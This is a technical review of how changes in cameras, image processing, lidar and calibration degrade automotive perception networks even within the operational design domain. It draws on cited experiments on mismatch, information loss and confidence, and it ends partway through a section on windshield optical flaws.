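# How camera, lidar and image-processing changes degrade driving perception, and why operating-domain descriptions miss them

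## How a road scene becomes data for a perception model

Cars with automated driving or driver-assistance functions rely on perception models, mostly neural networks, which use sensor data to produce a description of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians with their positions. Much of that data comes from cameras and, in many vehicles, some also comes from lidar (light detection and ranging), which measures distances with laser light. Engineers train a model on recordings from particular sensors, then install it in vehicles whose sensors are different or become different later. For example, a workshop may replace a windshield, a supplier may update the camera software, or a drop of water may land on a lens. Each of these changes the data that reaches the model, even when the street is the same.

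The *sensing chain* is everything between the scene and the model's input. For a camera, this means the windshield, lens, image sensor and image processor; for a lidar, it means the optics, scan pattern and processing. Mounting and calibration are also part of the chain. A *domain shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A *sensor-side shift* is a domain shift caused by a change in the sensing chain while the scene stays the same.

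Safety engineers specify an automated vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which its developers designed the driving system, such as dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. This description mostly covers the world outside the car, so a vehicle can stay inside its ODD while its sensing chain changes.

### The camera chain

Many forward-facing cameras sit behind the windshield, which bends light slightly and absorbs some of it. The windshield is therefore part of the camera's optics, though the camera's maker usually did not produce it. The lens then focuses the light onto the image sensor, an array of light-sensitive elements. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, explains that these elements cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the array with a mosaic of colour filters. The most common mosaic, the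 Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. Car cameras often use variants in which clear filters replace some of the coloured ones. Two cameras with different mosaics therefore produce different raw values for the same brake light.

Exposure sets how long the elements collect light, and gain sets how strongly the electronics amplify the resulting signal. If the exposure is too long, elements in bright areas saturate at their maximum value and detail there is lost. If it is too short, random noise hides detail in dark areas, and higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. Kühr and colleagues note that car cameras often widen the range of brightness they can capture by using several light-sensitive elements per pixel or by merging images taken with different settings.

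Most CMOS sensors then read out the array line by line, a method known as rolling shutter. Each image's rows therefore come from slightly different moments, which distorts the image when the camera moves. *Deep Learning for Camera Calibration and Beyond* (2023) lists skew and wobble among these distortions. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 centimetres between the first row and the last.

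Apart from some processing on the chip, the sensor's output is a *raw image*. The *image signal processor* (ISP), which may be hardware or software, turns it into a finished picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps for phones and other consumer cameras, and ISPs in cars perform many of the same ones. An unlit sensor still reports a small positive value, the black level, so the ISP subtracts it. Each position in the raw image holds only one colour, so the next step, demosaicing, estimates the other two from neighbouring positions. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore interpolated. White balance estimates the colour of the light falling on the scene and divides it out, so that a white van looks white both in sunshine and under a street lamp.

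Noise reduction smooths out random variation, but too strong a setting also removes fine detail. The tone curve maps raw brightness to output brightness. It has to compress the range somewhat, because raw values have 10 to 14 bits (1,024 to 16,384 levels) and the finished picture usually has 8 to 10 (256 to 1,024 levels). *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes sharpening as amplifying fine structure to make up for lens blur and the softness left by demosaicing. If the system also compresses the picture, for instance with JPEG, the image loses some of its finest detail. The order of the steps varies between ISPs, which may reduce noise early, late or twice.

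*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the ISP stages in mobile devices as designed for human viewers, although an engineer can also tune an ISP for a perception model. The tuning matters as much as the hardware. Delbracio and colleagues note that two manufacturers can buy the same ISP and tune it to produce visibly different pictures, and that some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. These examples involve consumer cameras, but changing the settings on a vehicle's camera also changes its image of the same road.

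### The lidar chain

A lidar brings its own light. In the usual design, which Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, call time of flight, a laser emits a short infrared pulse, a surface scatters it, and a photodetector picks up the small part that comes back. The distance is

r = cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt the delay between pulse and return. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A return from 100 metres away arrives after about two thirds of a microsecond. (Some lidars instead emit a continuous beam of varying frequency, which yields the speed of the target along with its distance.)

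Whether the detector registers a return at all depends on how much light comes back. Li and Ibanez-Guzman approximate the received power as

P = E × cηA / (2r²) × β × T

with E the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiving optics, β the reflectance of the target and T the share of light that survives the trip through the air. At ten times the distance, a hundredth of the power returns. The formula also shows how sensor and scene become entangled. E, η and A belong to the lidar, while r, β and T belong to the road, and all of them multiply. A laser that has lost half its pulse energy therefore produces the same return as a healthy one aimed at a surface half as reflective.

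One lidar pulse can produce several returns, for example a faint one from fog and a later one from the car behind it. Many lidars can be set to keep either the strongest return or the last. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) report in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that the two settings give the same result in clear weather, but that in thickening fog the last return agrees better with the reference measurement. A test on a clear day would miss this difference.

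A pulse measures one direction, so the lidar has to scan. Spinning lidars stack several lasers at fixed vertical angles and rotate them. The *beam count* is the number of scan lines this produces, for example 32 or 64. Some other designs use a tiny mirror on a chip, which can steer the beam along a programmed path. Others light up the whole scene at once and record it with a two-dimensional array of detectors, as a camera would. The spacing of the lines determines how many fall on an object. At a distance of 50 metres, about four lines cross a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall if the lines are half a degree apart, and about two if they are one degree apart.

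A lidar produces a *point cloud*, a list of points with three coordinates each and usually an intensity, which reflects how much light came back. Software can also arrange the points from one rotation in a grid. For the 32-beam lidar that Li and Ibanez-Guzman use, the grid has 32 rows and 1,800 columns, one column for every fifth of a degree. A scanning lidar records its data in sequence, as a rolling-shutter camera does, so *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) models both sensors in the same way. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres during one turn of a lidar that rotates ten times a second, so software has to correct the points for that motion.

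### Calibration

The system places a pixel or a laser return in the world using *calibration*, the stored values that describe the sensor's geometry. Intrinsic calibration covers the sensor's internal geometry, which means the focal length, image centre and lens distortion for a camera, and the exact angle of each laser for a spinning lidar. Extrinsic calibration covers where the sensor sits on the car and which way it points, with three numbers for position and three for direction.

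A system that combines lidar and camera data uses the extrinsic values to shift and rotate each lidar point into the camera's coordinates, then uses the intrinsic values to work out which pixel the point belongs to. An error of half a degree in the stored direction moves a point 50 metres away by about 44 centimetres, roughly the width of a person. This error can occur when a bracket bends and the stored values aren't updated, or when a workshop stores wrong values for a bracket that hasn't moved.

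### Separating the scene from the sensor

All of this fits into one formula for the model's input:

x = g(s, k)

Here s is the scene, including the light, the weather and any motion during the recording; k is the state of the sensing chain, from the glass in front of the lens to the stored calibration; and g is the physics and processing that turn s and k into the data x. If k changes, x changes even when s stays the same. A fleet could therefore drive the same streets in the same weather as during training and still produce data unlike what the model was trained on.

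The same idea appears in other fields. Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) writes the observed data as x = f(x₀), where x₀ is never observed and the map f can differ between training and use. His example is two photographs of a similar scene that look different because the cameras apply different tone curves. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term acquisition shift for changes in the data that arise when hospitals use different scanners or imaging protocols. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar formula, but its counterpart to k also includes lighting and background, which here belong to s.

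The boundary between s and k is not always clear. Rain wets both the road and the lens. Automatic exposure responds to what the camera has just recorded, so the exposure time depends on the scene. The simplest solution is to count the exposure program as part of k and the exposure time it sets as part of the result. Lens flare also involves both s and k, since the sun is in the scene but its light scatters in the optics.

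Changes in k also differ in how fast they come about:

| Timescale | Change | What differs in the sensing chain | What ends or corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Lens flare | Stray light inside the windshield or lens | The car turns, or a building hides the sun |
| Seconds | Droplets | The outer surface of the lens or sensor cover | Wiping, airflow or drying |
| A single step | Software update | ISP settings or lidar processing | Another update, or retraining |
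| A single step | Replaced windshield | The glass in front of the camera, and possibly the calibration | Recalibration, for the geometry only |
| A single step | New lidar | Beam count, scan pattern, intensity scale | Retraining, as far as the new data allow |
| Years | Ageing | Clarity of the optics, energy of the laser pulse | A new part |
| Years | Calibration drift | The real mounting angle, while the stored one stays the same | Recalibration |

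The timescale of a change affects how easily engineers can study it afterwards and whether training data include it. A software update has a date, so an engineer can compare recordings from before and after it. Droplets come and go within a single drive, so ordinary training data probably contain a few. Ageing has no such date and is too slow to appear within a single drive, so training data are less likely to include it.

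### Information loss and mismatch

When a model does worse after a change in k, the new data either no longer contains the information the model needs or contains it in a form the model never learned to use.

To separate the two, hold the mix of scenes fixed. Let R(k) be the error rate of a given model on data from a sensing chain in state k, and R∗(k) the lowest error rate that any model could reach on the same data. Statisticians know this minimum as the Bayes error. The model's excess is the distance between the two, R(k) − R∗(k), in line with the definition of excess error in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024). If the chain goes from state k₀ to state k₁, then

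R(k₁) − R(k₀) = [R∗(k₁) − R∗(k₀)] + [excess at k₁ − excess at k₀]

The first bracket is the *information loss* and the second the *mismatch*. The equation is plain bookkeeping and always holds.

A new tone curve that relabels brightness levels without merging any of them causes only mismatch. Anyone who knew the curve could undo it, so R∗ does not change. If saturation sets both a pale lorry and the bright sky behind it to the maximum value, the edge between them is missing from the data. Neither training nor later processing can restore it, because processing can discard information about the scene but cannot add any. If a new sensor is better than the old one, R∗ falls. A model trained on the old sensor can still make more errors than before, in which case the mismatch is larger than the total rise in error.

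Object detection experiments seldom report a single error rate. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Average precision* (AP) is precision, the share of detections that are correct, averaged over the levels of recall as the detector's confidence threshold varies. Higher values of both measures are better, so the signs in the equation swap, but the split otherwise works as before.

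Nobody can calculate R∗ for real traffic. Researchers can instead run a *retrained comparison*, in which they also train the same model on data from the changed sensor. For example, a hypothetical detector might score 60 AP on its original camera, 48 on a new one, and 55 on the new one after retraining. Retraining recovers 7 of the 12 lost points. Those 7 count as mismatch, and the remaining 5 count as information loss.

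That reading is exact only if the retrained model falls as far short of its own optimum as the original model did, and it may not. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) divides this excess into estimation error, the distance from the best model of the same type, and approximation error, the distance from there to the best model of any type. Either can grow in the retrained model, the first if there are fewer recordings from the new camera and the second if the network's design suits the old camera better. In both cases some of the 5 points would be mismatch after all, but more recordings could recover them only in the first case, while the second calls for a different network. If the retrained model instead gets more data or longer training than the original did, part of its gain has nothing to do with the sensor, and the information loss looks smaller than it is.

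## Why a trained network can fail when only the sensor changes

When a loss is due to mismatch, the information is still in the image, but the car's trained network doesn't use it. Researchers have four main, overlapping explanations for this. They have mostly tested them on networks that classify photographs, not ones that detect vehicles. These tests usually use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, a version of its 50,000 test images with 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but measuring the size of its effect in a driving system requires driving data.

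### Training on one sensor leaves the response to others open

Training adjusts a network f until its average error on the training data is small. If every recording comes from a sensing chain in the same state k₀, that average is

L(f) = average over scenes s of ℓ( f(g(s, k₀)), y )

where y is the correct answer for the scene and ℓ measures how wrong the output is. Only inputs of the form g(s, k₀) enter the average. Two networks that agree on all of them have the same training error, however much they disagree on images from a different camera, g(s, k₁). A test set from the original camera can't tell the two apart either. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, call this perhaps the simplest explanation for fragile networks: "there is no reason for them to be robust".

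Something as arbitrary as the random starting values can determine which of several equivalent networks training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this on a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random values at the start of the last training stage. The training images came from four types of camera, and the copies' scores varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test set. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and scores vary more on small samples, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (one-sided p = 0.007). If the new camera had simply produced harder images, all ten scores should have fallen by about the same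 amount.

The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, on ImageNet. On unchanged test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On strongly pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the clean images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. An experiment that trains only one network and reports how much performance it loses on a new camera therefore doesn't show how much that loss would vary between training runs.

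### Dependence on fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies make up edges, texture and grain. Yin and colleagues removed either the low or the high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested networks on what remained. With only high frequencies, the networks still reached more than 50% accuracy, although a person sees almost nothing in those pictures. With only low frequencies, which left simple blobs of colour, they reached more than 30%. Fine detail evidently helps tell classes apart, so it's unsurprising that networks trained in the usual way depend on it.

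Researchers measured this sensitivity by adding a single wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images and recording the error rate, one frequency at a time. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Much of what a sensing chain does falls in that sensitive range, including sharpening, defocus, noise reduction and the noise from higher gain. Changing the contrast mostly affects the low frequencies.

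Adding noise to the training images is a common remedy, but it makes networks more vulnerable to other image changes. In the experiments that Yin and colleagues discuss, networks trained with random noise or with small perturbations chosen to cause errors did better on noise and many kinds of blur, but worse on fog and low contrast. Training with the error-causing perturbations cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on a set of small test images under the strongest contrast change.

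A disturbance's frequency content doesn't fully explain its effect on a network. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as artificial fog. In the densest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for a network trained without the noise. Matching a disturbance's frequencies therefore does not substitute for training on the disturbance. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

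Researchers also disagree about what networks use fine detail for. According to an influential hypothesis, convolutional networks, which build up their output from small local filters, recognise objects mainly by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that these networks rely mostly on local shape. They also found that modern training methods and architectures considerably reduce this reliance. The disagreement may matter less for sensor changes, because blur damages small shapes as well as texture.

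### Averages stored from the training sensor

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a standard range by computing

output = (z − μ) / σ

Here z is an internal value of the network, and μ and σ are its mean and spread. During training, the layer calculates both from the current group of images, but in use it applies values stored from the training data. A change in the sensing chain changes z but not the stored μ and σ.

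Suppose an ISP's tone curve raises each linear brightness value to the power 1/2.2, so that a mid-grey surface with a value of 0.18 comes out at about 0.459. A software update changes the exponent to 1/1.8, and the same surface comes out at about 0.386. For simplicity, suppose also that a normalisation layer acts directly on this brightness, with a stored mean of 0.46 and a stored spread of 0.10. Its output for the grey surface falls from about 0 to about −0.7. Its output for a somewhat brighter surface, with a linear value of 0.25, falls from about +0.7 to about 0. In many networks the next step sets negative values to zero and passes on positive ones, so the signal from the brighter surface almost disappears.

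This is purely a mismatch, because each new value is the old one raised to the power 1.22. A new stored mean of about 0.39 would bring the grey surface back to 0 but wouldn't undo the whole change. The new curve shrinks small brightness differences by about a quarter where the old output was 0.1, and enlarges them by about a fifth where it was 0.9. No single mean and spread can correct both, although retraining could.

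Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, made this correction on ImageNet-C by recalculating the stored averages from the corrupted images, without using labels or changing the network's weights. A ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and it reached 48.6% with groups of only eight images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), a concurrent study, also reports a significant improvement from the same technique.

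The images were the same before and after the correction, so the 11.5 points it recovered must have been lost to mismatch. This figure is a lower limit because full retraining might recover more. Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifted averages and spreads explain most of the degradation, partly because error rises as the shift grows. That seems too strong, because the correction recovered less than a third of the points lost from the network's score of about 76% on clean images.

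Batch normalisation isn't the root cause either. The team also tested networks without it, using mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of an older network (lower is better). ResNet-50 scored 76.7 with batch normalisation, about 72 with either of two alternatives, and 62.2 with batch normalisation and recalculated averages. Schneider and colleagues suggest that networks using the alternatives undergo the same internal shift but absorb it in their weights, where it's harder to correct.

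The correction works only if many images share the same change. It made almost no difference when the team shuffled different corruptions together. It should therefore work better for an ISP update, which affects every image, than for droplets that come and go. In a car, the scene could also distort the new averages, because averages calculated in a tunnel would partly reflect the tunnel.

### Traces of the sensor as a cue

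The explanations so far treat the sensor as a background condition, but a network can also use traces of the sensor as evidence. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) found this by accident in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another, hoping it would have to recognise objects to do so. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one by a few pixels at random, so that the network couldn't take the shortcut of matching lines and textures that continued from one to the other.

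Some patches still matched others from the same position in different photographs, regardless of what they showed. The cause was chromatic aberration, in which a lens bends different colours by different amounts. In some cameras this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the rest, so the separation between green and magenta indicates where on the lens a patch came from. To confirm this, the team trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. For the tenth of images on which it did best, the typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta differences raised the error to 0.321. The network did poorly overall, so the cue was strong only in some photographs. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a milder fix, which blurs the colour information and leaves brightness unchanged.

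Ten years later, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other software to use. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the embedding how an image had been processed. Among encoders trained on images and captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the best ones allowed the classifier to identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. The team then masked 95% of each image to hide its content. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time for every encoder of this type, and more than 30% for some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time.

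An embedding can contain such traces without harming recognition, so the team also tested for harm. They classified each test image by the labelled images most similar to it. When all the labelled images had been processed one way and the test image another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical processing. For some encoders, accuracy changed much more when processing was correlated with class, for example when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's JPEG quality and images of the right class didn't. In another test, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. One encoder that otherwise almost always ranked the matching photograph first did so less than 85% of the time when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the query.

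These arrangements are extreme, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, but a vehicle fleet could produce a milder version. If an older camera recorded most of a company's snow scenes and a newer one most of its summer scenes, a network could learn to treat traces of the older camera in an image as a sign of snow. This shortcut would fail when the newer camera was used in winter. Adding images from more cameras to the training data wouldn't prevent this if each camera recorded different conditions.

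### Why confidence can stay high

It would help if a network became less certain whenever its sensor changed, because the car could then slow down or hand over control. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates confidence. For a choice between two classes, the usual formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|m|))

where m is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. With m = 3, the network is right and 95% confident. If a sensor change moves m to −3, the network is wrong and still 95% confident. Training fits the scores to images from the original sensor, and nothing in the usual error measure requires a smaller margin on unfamiliar images.

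Some evidence points the other way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often approach a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. In classification, this constant reflects how common each class was in training, which usually means low confidence. They traced the effect to the networks' later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the output depends mostly on fixed constants inside the network. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network.

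An object detector that behaved as Kang and colleagues describe wouldn't necessarily become cautious. A detector checks many places in each image, and most contain no object, so the best guess without looking at the image is "background", often with high confidence. The detector would then miss a pedestrian without giving any warning. Their experiments didn't include object detection, so this remains a prediction.

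Older and newer networks can also respond differently to image corruption. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones. The older networks became increasingly overconfident as corruption grew. The newer ones were underconfident on clean images, and corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which at first partly offset the underconfidence.

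Developers often correct a network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by a constant chosen on clean data. For one of the newer networks, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean images. For another, EVA, it widened the gap by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest, because it removed the underconfidence that had offset the overconfidence caused by corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling fitted on clean data also fails to correct for a later shift in large Earth-observation models, and that a system that sets aside only low-confidence cases lets confident errors through.

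Results from a real camera are more mixed. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, photographed 20 printed ImageNet pictures under five levels of light, each with automatic exposure and with 27 manual settings, and tested 12 model configurations on the photographs. A method called Lens, which chooses the exposure according to the model's own confidence, reached 87.0% accuracy in the set-up that gave the highest scores, against 58.9% for a random manual setting. The model's confidence was therefore a good guide for avoiding very bad exposures. But ordinary automatic exposure reached 87.6%, and always choosing the best manual setting for each picture and model would have given 95.8%. Part of this last gap is luck, because only one of the 27 settings has to produce a correct answer.

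The benchmark that introduced Lens found the opposite with the same 20 pictures: 49.0% for Lens and 28.4% for automatic exposure. Yuan and colleagues found that printing the pictures larger alone raised accuracy with automatic exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%. An apparent benefit of using confidence can therefore depend on how researchers photographed their test images.

Software designed to detect unfamiliar inputs has similar trouble. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took 202,000 photographs under varied light and camera settings for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* and found that existing detectors didn't cope with the changes. Even careful testing on an old camera is a poor guide to how a network will behave on a new one. Two of the retinal models that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly the same relationship between confidence and accuracy on the four familiar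 cameras, but markedly different relationships on the fifth.

### Gradual or sudden failure

People often say that performance drops sharply when a sensor changes. For a single image this is true in a trivial sense, since the answer is right until the margin m reaches zero and wrong after that. The average over many images depends on how their margins are distributed. Suppose a sensor change of size t lowers every margin by ct, where c is a constant. Then

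accuracy(t) = share of images with m > ct

Accuracy falls gradually as t grows if the original margins are spread out, but if most images have similar margins, it barely changes until ct reaches that value and then falls steeply.

Experiments have found both gradual and sudden losses of accuracy. Schneider and colleagues found that within one family of corruptions, such as blur or noise, error rose almost linearly with the shift in the network's internal averages. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly linear relation between average accuracy and how far an image's embedding moves. In the fog test by Yin and colleagues, the normally trained network's accuracy fell from 96.1% at the first of five levels to 94.8%, 94.0%, 90.7% and then 74.3%, with three quarters of the loss in the last step. But the steps between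 levels aren't equal physical amounts of fog, so part of the sudden drop may come from the scale.

Perception can fail suddenly even when the network's scores change smoothly, because both the sensor and the software that uses the scores have thresholds. In the sensor, a pixel can saturate, or a lidar return can become too weak to register. In the software, suppose a car's planner ignores detections below 50% confidence, and a new tone curve lowers the confidence of every detection by ten percentage points. A vehicle detected at 55% confidence drops to 45%, and the planner ignores it. Average precision (AP) wouldn't change, because it uses confidence only to rank the detections, and their ranking stays the same. An experiment that reports only AP can therefore miss this sudden failure.

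### What large-scale pretraining changes

Most of the early experiments used networks trained only on ImageNet. Many developers now start from a model pretrained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Web collections contain pictures from many cameras and processing methods, so k varies during pretraining, and a network that depends heavily on one camera's output should do worse on that data.

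Results from 2020 already showed a large benefit. Schneider and colleagues compared the same network with and without pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Pretraining lowered its mean corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7. Recalculating the stored averages lowered the error by 9.9 without pretraining but by only 0.1 with it, so pretraining seems to have removed the problem that the recalculation corrects. D'Amour and colleagues report accuracy for ResNet-50 and for BiT, a larger network pretrained on a collection called JFT-300M, with each corruption at its strongest:

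| Test images | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | BiT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 46.2% |

BiT's size probably accounts for part of this advantage. The Instagram comparison is cleaner, because the network's design stayed the same.

Newer work shows that the weakness persists in a milder form. Liu and colleagues tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models, pretrained on 400 million image–caption pairs and 142 million images respectively. They applied nine image changes, including blur, noise, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, and judged the models generally not robust. How far an embedding moves is hard to interpret by itself, but the changes also reduced accuracy. For example, a frosted-glass blur lowered one classifier's ImageNet accuracy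 by 9.4%. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were consistently more stable than convolutional networks of similar size with the same pretraining.

Varied training data alone doesn't remove traces of the camera. In the study by Ramos and colleagues, the encoders trained on images and captions held the strongest traces, despite their very large training collections. Encoders trained only on images, with heavy artificial changes to colour and geometry, generally held the weakest. The team also trained a caption-based encoder with and without such changes, and the changes reduced the traces. They don't name a definite cause, because many training collections are private and retraining the largest models is expensive.

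Fine-tuning can also change how well a pretrained network copes with altered images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 versions of BiT from the same pretrained model, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on unchanged images and 1.9 points on images with strongly altered contrast. A driving model fine-tuned on recordings from a single type of camera could vary in the same way, so developers would need to test the finished model on a new camera even if the pretrained model had coped well with it.

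## Experiments with simulated cameras and injected camera faults

Software can calculate the images that two different cameras would take of one virtual scene, or alter a recorded image the way a fault would. The scene s then stays the same and only the sensing chain k changes, so any change in a model's score comes from the sensing chain. Road tests can't keep the scene exactly the same, because traffic, light and viewpoint all change a little between recordings. The weakness of using software is that the new k is a simulation of a camera or a fault, and the simulation may be wrong.

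### Cameras simulated from the light up

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, first showed why ordinary recordings can't isolate the camera's effect. They trained a separate version of a car detector on 3,000 images from each of three public driving datasets and tested each version on all three. The version trained on KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe, reached an average precision (AP) of 89.5 out of 100 on other KITTI images but only 25.4 on Berkeley Deep Drive, which contains images from many cameras. The cameras may explain part of that gap, but the streets and labels also differ. KITTI's labels leave out cars less than 25 pixels high, while Berkeley Deep Drive's include them.

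The team therefore simulated both the streets and the cameras. One program placed cars, pedestrians, buildings and trees in about 4,000 city scenes and traced light through each scene and a wide-angle lens. A second program converted the light into the digital output of a sensor modelled on a real automotive machine-vision chip. The researchers then changed one camera property at a time, trained a detector from scratch on each version and tested the detectors across versions, so many of the changes can be compared with and without retraining. The standard deviation between repeated training runs was well below one point. The results cover only cars, because the virtual pedestrians were less realistic.

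| Change to the camera | Original detector, original camera | Original detector, changed camera | Retrained detector, changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sensor to monochrome (10 bits) | 79.5 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Monochrome, 10 bits to 8 | 78.6 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Monochrome, 8 bits to 10 | 78.6 | 62.3 | 78.6 |
| Colour, 10 bits to 16 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Exposure for the image centre to exposure for the brightest part | 79.3 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
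| Colour, 10 bits to 8 | 79.0 | 21.3 | 37.5 |

The colour filters made almost no difference to car detection, although Liu and colleagues note that they might matter more for traffic lights. The number of bits had a large effect on detectors trained with a different number. In the second, third and fourth rows, retraining recovered the whole loss, so the loss was due entirely to the mismatch between training and test images.

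Exposure gave the opposite result. When the brightest part of the scene, usually the sky, set the exposure, cars in shadow came out very dark. AP fell by 8.7 points and retraining recovered only half a point, so nearly all the loss came from information missing from the images. In support of this, the detector trained on the dark images scored 77.3 on images exposed for the centre, so it had learned to recognise cars well enough and scored lower on the dark images because of their poor quality.

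Comparing detectors after retraining can greatly overstate information loss. In the last row, AP is still 41.5 points lower after retraining, but it rose to about 80 when the team demosaiced the 8-bit data. Demosaicing can't add information about the scene, so the raw 8-bit images must already have contained what the detector needed, in a form that this network couldn't learn to use from 3,000 examples. Demosaicing made no significant difference at 10 or 16 bits, so a conclusion drawn from 8-bit data alone would have been wrong for those depths, and vice versa.

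Liu and colleagues also varied the tone curve by raising the raw values to different powers. Detectors trained and tested with the same exponent did about equally well at every exponent. Detectors transferred well between exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, but poorly between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.3 and 1. In theory, this is the expected result for a change that a known formula could reverse.

Larger pixels on a sensor of the same size produce a coarser image. Increasing the pixel size from 1.5 to 6 micrometres reduced the image width from 2,546 to 634 pixels, and AP generally fell even when the detector was trained and tested at the same pixel size. A detector trained on coarse images worked well on images twice as fine, but one trained on fine images did poorly on coarser ones. The detector trained with 6-micrometre pixels scored slightly higher on images with 3-micrometre pixels than on those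 with 6-micrometre pixels.

To check the simulation's realism, the team trained detectors on simulated images and tested them on real ones. These detectors scored 61.7 on KITTI, compared with 67.5 for detectors trained on real images from Berkeley Deep Drive and 64.7 for those trained on real images from Cityscapes. The simulated camera was therefore nearly as good a substitute for KITTI's camera as other real cameras were. This is good evidence that the simulated images are realistic overall, but it doesn't confirm the size of each effect in the table.

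### Windshields that pass inspection and still blur the image

The simulations above left out the windshield. This hardly mattered for ordinary car cameras, because the blur from a windshield was smaller than one pixel. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) explain in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* that it does matter for the telephoto cameras that carmakers now use to recognise distant objects. Every windshield has its own pattern of flaws, so customers' cars differ optically from the few test cars that recorded the training data.

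Light from a distant point reaches the car as flat waves. Uneven glass delays some parts of each wave more than others, and the lens then focuses the point into a smear. Let W(x, y) be the delay, expressed as a distance, at each position in the lens opening. Factories have long inspected windshields by measuring refractive power, which is how strongly the glass acts as a lens. It equals the second derivative of W, and the inspection standard covers only the horizontal and vertical directions:

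D_x = ∂²W/∂x² and D_y = ∂²W/∂y²

Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, show that a windshield could have a lot of oblique astigmatism, which blurs the image along a diagonal, and still pass inspection. The inspection can miss this flaw because it has the form W = cxy, where c is a constant, and the second derivatives of W with respect to x and y are both zero for any value of c.

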